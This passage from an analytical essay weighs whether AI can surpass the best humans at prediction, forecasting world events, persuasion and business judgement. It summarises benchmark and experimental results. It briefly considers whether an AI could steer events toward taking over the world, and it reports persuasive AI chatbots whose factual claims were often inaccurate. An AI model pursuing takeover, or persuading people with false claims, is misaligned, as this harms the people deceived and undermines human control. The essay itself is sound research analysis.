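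- The parts of the brain relevant to a prediction may not be behaving chaotically.
- Chaotic activity can have stable averages, as the weather does. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day in July ten years from now, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.
- People can imagine themselves in someone else's position, which works because human brains are similar.

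These replies make the ceiling argument more plausible by limiting it to detailed predictions. They also leave more room for superhuman skill, because plans can rely on anything that stays regular, and an AI might find regularities that people have missed. Heninger and Johnson accept this possibility but add that the averages can also change unpredictably. A business plan based on typical consumer behavior could fail if that behavior shifts. They also don't claim to know how much the chaos in individual neurons affects what people do.

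### Steering instead of predicting

An agent that can act repeatedly may not need long-range predictions. A person can balance a broom on one hand by making small corrections, without knowing which way it would fall if left alone. Suppose again that errors double every two days, or grow by about 41% a day. Without corrections, an initial error would be more than 32,000 times larger after 30 days. If the planner instead removes half of the error every day, which requires predicting no more than a day ahead, the error shrinks by about 29% a day.

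Another option is to avoid chaos. AI Impacts points out that a pinball player can aim away from the parts of the board where the ball's path is least predictable, and that city planners try to keep traffic flowing smoothly. A company can sign a long-term contract for a raw material instead of forecasting its price.

This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence is useless over long periods, and it gives fast systems an additional advantage because they can make corrections more often. It doesn't make it plausible that an AI could change its tone of voice once and set off a precise chain of events that ends with it taking over the world. AI Impacts dismisses such stories because chaos would make the next step unpredictable somewhere in the chain. Steering requires continued access to the system, measurements that arrive in time and enough power to correct what has gone wrong. Controlling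 the weather, for example, would require adjustments every day, according to AI Impacts. Rivals can also steer the system in the opposite direction.

### When a small edge is enough

Even if AI could be only slightly better than people, that advantage might decide a contest made up of many separate decisions. Suppose an AI makes a series of independent even-money bets and has a 51% chance of winning each one. The table shows its chance of finishing with more wins than losses, with ties making up the rest.

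| Number of bets | More wins than losses | More losses than wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 35% |
| 100 | 54% | 38% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 2% |

An advantage that would be hard to notice over ten decisions is almost certain to matter over 10,000. Speed and copying help because they let a system make more decisions, even if no single decision is better. A trading firm or an online advertiser could therefore earn a lot from forecasts only slightly more accurate than a rival's.

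The calculation assumes that the edge lasts and that the bets don't all fail together. A financial crisis can cause losses on thousands of trades at once. Traders can also erase an edge by acting on it. If they discover that a share usually rises on Mondays, they will buy it on Fridays until the pattern disappears. And some of the most important decisions come up too rarely for a small edge to add up. A government deciding whether to go to war usually can't test its forecaster on thousands of similar wars first, and being right 51% of the time instead of 50% would help little with that one decision.

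## Forecasting world events: how close the best humans are to the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting is easier to test than most claims about limits on performance, because forecasters already measure their accuracy. The best human records belong to superforecasters, people who have repeatedly ranked among the most accurate in large tournaments. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, provide a second standard. A price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%.

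By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best people on questions that resolve within a few months. It is much less clear how far either could still improve.

### The claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark with 500 yes-or-no questions in each round. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Market questions more often concern one-off events.

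In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The highest-ranked system came from Cassi AI, and others from xAI and Google DeepMind. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. On dataset questions, 17 systems were ahead of the superforecasters on a provisional leaderboard.

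The human forecasts date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one round of questions. The AI systems answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. For market questions, the institute subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's (Dominus, 2026, *The Copier Line*). Lower scores are better. On the 57 market questions from the human round that have resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.100, which gives an adjusted score of −0.017. Cassi's system has an adjusted score of −0.022.

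Cassi's lead of 0.005 is small compared with the uncertainty. The confidence intervals Dominus calculated for the two scores imply a standard error of about 0.012 for the difference between them.

"Statistically indistinguishable" also means only that the institute's data didn't rule out equal accuracy, not that the data established it. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the figure is about 15%. With few enough questions, the test would fail to distinguish almost any two forecasters. The institute says its results fit parity better than an AI lead, and that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. It planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

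### Was the human baseline too weak?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the institute had compared improving AI systems with human results that were two years old. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers as news arrives, and earlier research found that teams of forecasters beat individuals.

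This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the benchmark uses the median of the superforecasters' answers, and a group's median usually beats most of its members. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* thought it was unfair to AI to make a single model compete with a crowd, but the leading AI systems now combine several models too.

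Good Judgment also doubts that the questions test judgment. Even the market questions include one on whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and another on whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A system with good access to statistics has an advantage on both. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the benchmark has only yes-or-no questions, while most of the company's clients want probabilities for several outcomes or for a range of values.

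Because many systems are tested, one may also pass the human mark by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that some superforecasters raised this problem in a survey published in February 2026. The median superforecaster in that survey nevertheless expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, sooner than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033).

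### Does anyone beat the market?

ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent market price for each market question, so a system can do fairly well by repeating the price. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. The superforecasters saw these prices too, and some mentioned them in their explanations.

Dominus compared the accuracy of 527 entries with the market's. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly less accurate and none was significantly more accurate. Without that correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters looked better than the market. But about 90 entries had results compatible with being as accurate as the market, and chance alone would make about two of those look better. Other people had singled out these two before Dominus ran the tests, so luck is a less likely explanation for their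 results than it would be for two entries picked afterward.

Dominus's test was also slightly harder than matching the prices in the question list. It used the prices on the day forecasts were due, ten days after those in the list, when traders knew more. The later prices had a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.084 for the earlier ones, so an entry that copied the list's prices would tend to lose.

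The price accounts for most of the accuracy of simple systems. ForecastBench publishes its results on a scale where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own simple AI systems, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

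Better evidence that AI can add something to a market price comes from a system built at Bridgewater, an investment firm. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested it on 1,610 questions from a heavily traded prediction market. The system was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining its forecasts with the market's gave better results than the market alone. Copying the price couldn't have produced that improvement, so the market's prices left out some useful information and were not at the limit of accuracy.

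The test used past questions, so the answers could have leaked to the system. Alur and colleagues built a process to detect leaks and also ran the system on live markets, where its forecasts were competitive with the market price, though the sample was small.

AI did less well in a Financial Times test. According to Good Judgment, the newspaper compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onward. The AI only matched the market and, according to its own explanations, had relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters did better, partly because they were certain of a cut in September 2025 while the market gave it a little over 90%. One correct call like this is weak evidence. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score by only 0.006 if the cut happens, but worsens it by 0.154 if it doesn't.

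More recent evidence that people can beat markets has a similar weakness. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for its forecasters on 16 races, compared with 0.101 for Polymarket, a large prediction market. One race was still undecided, but the superforecasters led whichever way it went. Five races that Democrats won account for the whole gap, and Iowa alone accounts for about 40% of it. In all five, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a better chance than Polymarket did. Someone who leaned toward Democrats in every race would also have done well that year, so the results amount to much less than 16 independent tests.

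### Bots against professionals

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by having people and AI answer the same new questions. It pays a team of ten professionals with excellent records on the site, known as Pros, and lets anyone enter an AI system, or bot. In spring 2026, the Pros and bots had 99 questions in common, such as whether a company would file to go public by a certain date. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. This gave them some of the advantages that Good Judgment says superforecasters lacked on ForecastBench.

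Metaculus picks the ten best bots using other questions, so that luck on the shared ones can't affect who makes the team. It then combines each side's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. The bots' score on a question is

100 × ln(b / h),

where b is the probability the bots gave to what happened and h is the probability the humans gave. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the humans did better. The last column of the table shows what each average score would mean on a single question where the Pros gave the right answer 70%.

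| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability if the Pros said 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The summer result, published on December 1 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), was almost a tie. If the two sides were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear 93.5% of the time. But the sample is too small to prove that they are equal. The confidence interval for spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots' true level could have been equivalent to saying anything from about 67% to 72% when the Pros said 70%.

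The best individual forecasters were still mostly human. When Metaculus ranked bots and Pros individually, Pros took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the first four. The difference between the team and individual results suggests that combining forecasts helps bots more than Pros, but individual rankings based on about 100 questions depend heavily on luck.

The tie came sooner than a simple extrapolation suggested. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass the Pros by mid-2027. That projection was for models that Metaculus runs with one standard prompt, while the best bots use more elaborate methods.

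### Why one cup settles little

In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and bots. Hindustan Times reports that AIs took first, second and fifth place, ahead of hundreds of entrants. The winner was Jeffrey Liang's bot, which he says he built in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat the bots of four startups that had together raised more than $15 million.

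A cup like this has only about fifty questions. Suppose the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.1/√n, which is 0.014 for 50 questions. If one forecaster is truly better by 0.01, the other will still finish ahead about 24% of the time. It would take 400 questions for a lead of 0.01 to reach twice its standard error, and 1,600 for a lead of 0.005. (The Cup uses a different score, but the problem is the same.)

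A large field adds to the problem. If 100 equally good forecasters competed over 50 questions, the winner would typically beat the average by about 0.025 through luck alone. The Cup's results also suggest that luck matters a lot. Only two of the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer contest, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

The Cup also rewards being close to the right answer for longer, which favors a bot that can update its forecasts at any hour. And the people who enter aren't necessarily the best in the world. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. Together with the contests against Pros, the AI win makes it hard to believe that the best people are still far ahead, but it doesn't show that they are behind.

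### Reeves's case for a low ceiling

If AI has only just caught up with the best human forecasters, its results can't yet show how much better forecasting could get. Daniel Reeves thinks there may be very little room for improvement. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* describes his evidence, a 2010 study by Goel, Reeves and colleagues that compared prediction markets with simple statistical models.

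For American football games, the model used only home advantage and the teams' records of wins and losses. Traders could also use news about injuries, tactics and anything else they thought relevant, and they had a financial incentive to forecast accurately. Yet the markets' typical error was only about 3% smaller than the model's for football, and about 6% smaller for films' box-office revenue. The study measured errors by the square root of the average squared error, so in a squared measure such as the Brier score, the improvements would roughly double, to about 6% and 12%. If so much extra information and effort improve forecasts so little, perhaps most of the remaining error is irreducible.

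Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies that sports leagues work hard to keep games uncertain. They cap teams' spending on players and give weak teams the first choice of new ones, because few people would watch a contest whose winner was obvious. Small improvements in forecasting can therefore be impressive. Going from the simple model to the market reduced the error half as much as adding data on how good the two teams were to an even simpler model. The film model also had more data than one might expect. It used the number of screens that would show each film and how often people searched for it online, which is enough to tell a blockbuster from an obscure independent film.

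Goel and colleagues anticipated the point about sports by looking separately at games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, which made up 37% of the data. The market's typical error in these games was 13.0, compared with 13.5 for the simple model, still a gap of only about 4%.

Alexander isn't convinced, because the best forecasters do much better on world events than the market did in the sports data. The market's Brier score was about 0.04 better than that of someone who always answered 50%, while Metaculus Pros beat that baseline by about 0.13.

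That comparison shows that world events are easier to predict than football games, but it is weak evidence of how much better than the Pros a forecaster could do. Almost anyone would give a very low probability to the United States bombing Canada next month, and would score nearly 0.25 better on that question than someone who said 50%. If half the questions were that easy, those questions alone could improve the average score of a person with no special skill by about 0.125.

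Reeves's evidence is also limited because it compares two methods of forecasting with each other, not with the best possible forecast. Both methods might miss a pattern that a better forecaster could find, as weather forecasters did before modern meteorology. Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters at about 70%.

### Three guesses at the limit

To estimate how far AI could go, Alexander uses a scale on which an average person scores about 0, the best AI forecasters 30, professional superforecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He then makes three guesses, which he calls anchors, by assuming that the remaining room for improvement resembles a past improvement.

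The first anchor uses Reeves's comparison. If AI improves on the best human forecasters by as much as markets improved on simple models, it will reach about 56.

The second uses Samotsvety, a team of exceptional forecasters whose published record suggests a score of about 50. That is 15 points above ordinary professionals. If AI can beat Samotsvety by another 15, it will reach 65.

The third comes from chess. When computers first beat the world champion, a handicap of one pawn was enough to give people the advantage again. The best programs can now give up about 2.4 pawns, which Alexander rounds up to three because the programs may still be improving. He estimates that three pawns are worth about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. If the distance from the best forecasters to the limit is likewise three times the gap between Samotsvety and professionals,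 the limit is about 85.

Alexander uses a prediction market to show what each limit would mean. If the market puts the probability of an event at 50% and the event is going to happen, the AI's forecast would average 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the anchor. These averages understate the improvement because they include cases in which the evidence misled the AI.

Suppose the AI says either 0.5 + d or 0.5 − d, equally often, and is well calibrated. When the event happens, its average forecast is

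(0.5 + d)² + (0.5 − d)² = 0.5 + 2d².

For this to equal 54%, d must be about 0.14, so the AI would forecast 64% or 36%. Its Brier score on such questions would be 0.25 − d², compared with 0.25 for the market.

| Anchor | Limit | Average forecast when the event happens | Typical forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets over simple models | 56 | 54% | 36% or 64% | 0.23 |
| Samotsvety over professionals | 65 | 56% | 33% or 67% | 0.22 |
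| Chess handicap | 85 | 62% | 26% or 74% | 0.19 |

Even the lowest anchor would be very valuable to a trader. Buying a contract for 50 cents when it has a 64% chance of paying $1 gives an average return of 28%, ignoring fees and the trade's effect on the price.

But Alexander admits that the anchors are very rough. He guessed some of the scores, relied partly on AI for the calculations and used a logarithmic scale on which a point doesn't always represent the same improvement. Samotsvety's score comes from a record the team publishes to advertise itself, and one reviewer thought 40 was more realistic than 50. With 40, the team's lead over professionals would be only 5 points, and the second anchor would fall from 65 to 45. The third would fall from 85 to 55 if three gaps are added to Samotsvety's score. Alexander's own numbers don't produce 85 either, since three gaps of 15 points give 80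 if added to the professionals' score and 95 if added to Samotsvety's.

A more basic problem with the chess anchor is that skill decides nearly everything in chess, because both players can see the whole board and no dice are involved. The handicap therefore measures how much skill was missing, but not how much an election depends on chance.

Future results will be more informative than any of the anchors. Alexander reports that bots have been gaining about 0.9 points a month, which would take them past the best people by mid-2027. If they keep improving well beyond that level, the claim of a low ceiling will be hard to defend. If they level off near the Pros, that would support Reeves, but not conclusively, because the Pros could be keeping pace with AI by using it. Telling the Future and Hindustan Times both report that top forecasters already use AI for research.

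### Where the gains come from

Much of the AI systems' strength comes from reading more than a person has time for. For one Metaculus question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel. Telling the Future estimates that AI can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take its author a week. The author used to think intuitive judgment was central to forecasting, but now suspects people often use it because a proper analysis would take too long.

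AI's lower cost is easier to demonstrate than any gain in accuracy. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system read and cited 212 sources in five minutes, for $8, and gave a 7% chance. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. Getting a similar answer no longer requires a professional, although the agreement doesn't show that the forecasts are right.

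Longer thinking also helps. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight did better at the higher one. The average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 against the other models rose from 4.6 to 11.3. The eight comparisons used the same questions, so they weren't fully independent.

Combining forecasts helps up to a point. In summer, the ten best bots nearly tied with the Pros, but the median of all 274 scored −12.08. Adding weaker forecasters presumably introduced shared errors, which averaging can't remove.

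How a system resolves disagreements also affects its accuracy. In Bridgewater's system, several agents research a question separately. When Alur and colleagues had another model read all the forecasts and choose a final answer, it did worse than a simple average because it gave too much weight to unusual opinions. They got better results when a supervising model identified facts the agents disagreed about and searched for the answers.

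The last step corrects for language models' tendency to give forecasts too close to 50%, such as 60% when 85% would be justified. A formula can move forecasts away from 50% by changing the odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the formula squares the odds, a forecast of 60% becomes 69%, because its odds rise from 1.5 to 2.25, and a forecast of 90% becomes almost 99%.

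Developers can also test changes to a system on the same past events as often as they like, provided the system has no access to the outcomes, whereas a person can't retake the test after learning them.

The most spectacular claims about AI forecasting come from people who sell it. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Preseen's co-founder Theo Summer used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Hindustan Times calls this the sixth-best return in the market's history. But with so many traders, some would get extraordinary results by luck, and those are the ones who attract attention.

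Such profits can also come from speed, because a bot can search hundreds of small markets for mistakes that no person has had time to correct, even if its forecasts are no better than a professional's. The trader told Alexander that he couldn't repeat the result, because his AI had already taken most of the easy profits and similar systems were now competing with it. FutureSearch's gain of 6% on a $100,000 portfolio between June and September is less dramatic, and the period is too short to prove much.

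### Questions that remain hard

Nearly all these tests use questions about whether a particular event will happen within a few months. Decision-makers more often need to know what will happen if they choose one policy over another. The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock-market crash would be if a certain party won an election. About a year later, in a 2026 discussion with Astral Codex Ten, researchers at the institute said they expected steady improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions.

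Even a perfect conditional forecast may not reveal what causes what. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the economy is bad in an election year. The opposition wins 75% of the time if it is bad and 25% of the time if it is good. Whoever wins, the economy has an 80% chance of being bad the following year if it is bad now, and a 10% chance if it is good. The correct conditional forecasts are then:

- If the opposition wins, there is a 57% chance of a bad economy the following year.
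- If the government wins, there is a 23% chance.

In this example, the winner has no effect. Voting for the opposition seems disastrous only because an opposition victory is a sign that the economy was already bad.

One remedy is to compare only cases in which the economy starts out the same, which makes the difference disappear. Real questions involve many such factors, and ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, more than a person could forecast but not too many for an AI. It is hard to know which factors to include, and hard to check the answer, because nobody can rerun an election with a different winner.

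The institute is therefore testing AI on Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to measure the effect of that change directly. However, skill in predicting the game may not carry over to real governments.

Forecasts about AI itself have also been weak. Alexander says that human and AI superforecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, that year. The forecasters may rely too much on the past pace of change. But if the same mistaken assumption about the pace of AI affects every such forecast, the misses may count as one large error.

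Forecasting skill matters at least most of a year ahead. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited by Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, believes people still have an advantage over AI on questions that span years, but good AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this.

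Ideally, researchers would take an AI that knew nothing about recent decades and have it forecast the events of those decades. But a model trained only on older text would have much less to learn from than current models do. If it forecast badly, researchers would have to work out whether the events were unpredictable or the model was too weak.

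## Persuasion and business judgement

Unlike forecasters, who only have to say what will happen, persuaders and managers have to get other people to do things, and those people can resist, adapt and disagree with one another. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuasion, and Barak and Edelman doubted that an AI chief executive would have much advantage over a human one. Researchers have since tested the claim about persuasion fairly directly, but only a small part of the claim about chief executives.

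### Debaters and canvassers against AI

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, such as raising the state pension age. They then chatted, typically for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI that argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. They were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the persuasive effect is how much further opinions moved than in that group.

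The researchers tried hard to find strong human opponents. They ran a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

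| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters only with the AI systems in the same experiment. On that comparison, AI led by 6.0 points before coaching.

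During eight hours of coaching, debaters could practice against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see which of their own conversations had worked and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterward they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, an increase that could be due to chance.

The debaters beat random members of the public by 3.6 points, and AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. AI could not have led by that much if the best humans had been close to the ceiling for this task. Even the best individual human across the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. Each person's estimate is adjusted toward the group average to allow for luck. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI's, but chance would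 have produced about 16 if everyone had been exactly as good as the AI.

### What speed contributed

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore added a restricted AI that waited about as long as a debater and wrote about as much. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI beat the restricted one by 4.2 points.

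This supports the claim that speed can make top-human skill superhuman, and is close to a direct test of it. The AI was about as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters when limited to human pace, and clearly more persuasive than them at its own pace.

But typed chat with strangers especially favours a fast writer. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, while people speak at roughly 150, and an AI can't usefully talk much faster than a listener can follow. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply, so the debaters couldn't use prepared paragraphs. With about eight and a half minutes per message, a debater could write as much as the AI did. The experiment doesn't show whether the AI would still win an exchange of letters, because it restricted speed and length together.

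Running the AI even faster would add little, as Amdahl's law predicts, because the reader is now the slow part. At 240 words a minute, a person takes 8.6 minutes to read seven replies of 294 words each, which is more than half the length of a typical conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI used its speed to supply more information. It made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted version. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. People rated the restricted AI almost 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they learned, but only 6 to 7 points lower on how enjoyable it was and how well it understood them.

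The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The reported increase after coaching implies that the debaters made about 4.6 claims per conversation, yet they tied with a restricted AI that made 12. Each of their claims was apparently more persuasive, or they persuaded people in ways that a count of claims misses. So there is little sign that the AI won because its arguments were better word for word.

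### Real money

People can change a survey answer without giving up any money, so the fourth experiment gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve.

In the results published in June, AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence above the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence. The researchers describe AI as nearly three times as effective. That ratio is imprecise because the confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 0 to 12.8 pence, but chance is not a plausible explanation for AI's lead of 10.8 pence. The canvassers also had to type, which may not suit people who usually raise money in person.

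The explanation for AI's lead is less clear here because the researchers didn't test a restricted AI on donations. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven techniques the researchers measured, such as stirring emotion and getting people to plan how they would give, although its instructions covered only one. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but they found no evidence that the approaches that changed opinions most also changed behavior most. An AI that wins arguments by supplying facts may therefore need some other advantage to get people to act.

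### Signs of leveling off

Earlier research had suggested that AI's persuasiveness would stop growing at about the human level. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, showed 25,982 Americans a short political message from one of 24 language models, a message from a human researcher, or no message. Larger models were more persuasive on average, but the gains shrank quickly. The leading models of the time were not significantly more persuasive than one with seven billion parameters, and no model significantly beat the human messages. Size seemed to help mainly because larger models wrote coherently and stayed on topic. The leading models already did this perfectly, so the researchers expected the gains from size to reach a limit soon.

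That prediction was only about single messages, and AI got past the limit by holding conversations. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that a conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Among nearly 77,000 British participants, several other changes also helped:

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect |
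|---|---|
| 100 times the computing power in pretraining | 3.2 points |
| 10 times the computing power | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Choosing the best of at least 12 replies, open models | 2.3 |
| The same, leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Tailoring arguments to the person | 0.4 |

If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.6 points, gaining the 4.6 points that separated AI from elite debaters would take roughly 800 times as much computing power. Training after the first stage can bring improvement with much less. Two versions of GPT-4o, which were probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

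The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then used it to choose between replies. This method of repeated attempts with an imperfect verifier helped the leading models less, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter. Training a model to copy the most successful conversations added almost nothing.

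Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of all these methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition they tested. Almost 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims don't seem to cause the persuasion, because telling one model to make up facts didn't make it more persuasive. A model that makes many claims quickly may get more of them wrong.

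Their 2025 results therefore show diminishing returns, but not a ceiling at the human level. They suggested that AI might overtake even elite persuaders because it could produce so much information so quickly, and the contest with debaters supported this. They also mention theories that set hard limits on how far anyone can be persuaded. Such limits must exist, since a person who already agrees completely can't agree more, but the experiments don't show where they are.

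### Outside a paid survey

The effects of persuasion also fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the 2026 experiments, the researchers contacted participants again in September, typically 5 to 10 months after their conversations, and found that the effects of both AI and human persuaders had shrunk substantially. When participants from the donation experiment received another £1, the earlier persuasion had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

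Finding willing listeners may be a bigger obstacle. Few people will spend 14 minutes discussing the pension age with a chatbot unless they are paid. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaign methods, including the cost of reaching people, but concludes that traditional campaigns are much easier to expand. In the 2026 experiments, AI shifted opinions almost twice as far as canvassers did, but it would have less effect overall if only a third as many people finished a conversation with it.

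People might also learn to distrust AI's arguments, though there is little evidence of this so far. In one experiment that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, labeling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Trust between people who know each other may be a more important limit. The debaters and canvassers were strangers to their audience, and a friend or family doctor might do better.

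These results contradict the general claim that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion, at least in writing. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was only about persuading people to act against their own interests, with real consequences, so the opinion experiments don't test it. The donation experiment is more relevant because participants gave away money, but they gave at most £1 and may have been glad to help. No one has tested whether AI would outperform a skilled fraudster at persuading people to hand over their savings.

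### Ranking 30 ventures

Business judgement has been tested on a smaller scale. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a contest to predict which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. The entrants made their predictions while the fundraising was still under way, so no model could have seen the results in training. They all worked from the same 500-word summaries, which left out the projects' names and the money raised so far.

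About 20 language models each compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons per model. A group of 346 people with management experience shared the same comparisons, making three each. Three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects on camera, without digital tools.

The main measure was Spearman's rank correlation,

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

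where n is the number of projects and d is the difference between a project's predicted and actual place. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0 on average. The third column of the table converts each correlation into a typical error (the square root of the average d²).

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Typical error | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 6 places | 79% |
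| Best investor | 0.45 | 9 places | 67% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 11 places | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 12 places | about 52% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 12 places | 50% |

GPT-5 and most of its variants scored between 0.67 and 0.71. The summaries must therefore have contained useful information that these people missed, so not all of their errors were due to unpredictable customers.

It is less clear that the models beat the best people. The investors were current students or recent graduates with experience in fields such as banking and consulting, a much weaker standard than world-champion debaters. Even so, the gap between the best model and the best investor could be due to chance (p = 0.063). With 30 projects and about 20 models, the top score is probably also partly luck. In a second contest with 26 other projects, the same models generally did well, but their correlations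 were somewhat lower and no people took part.

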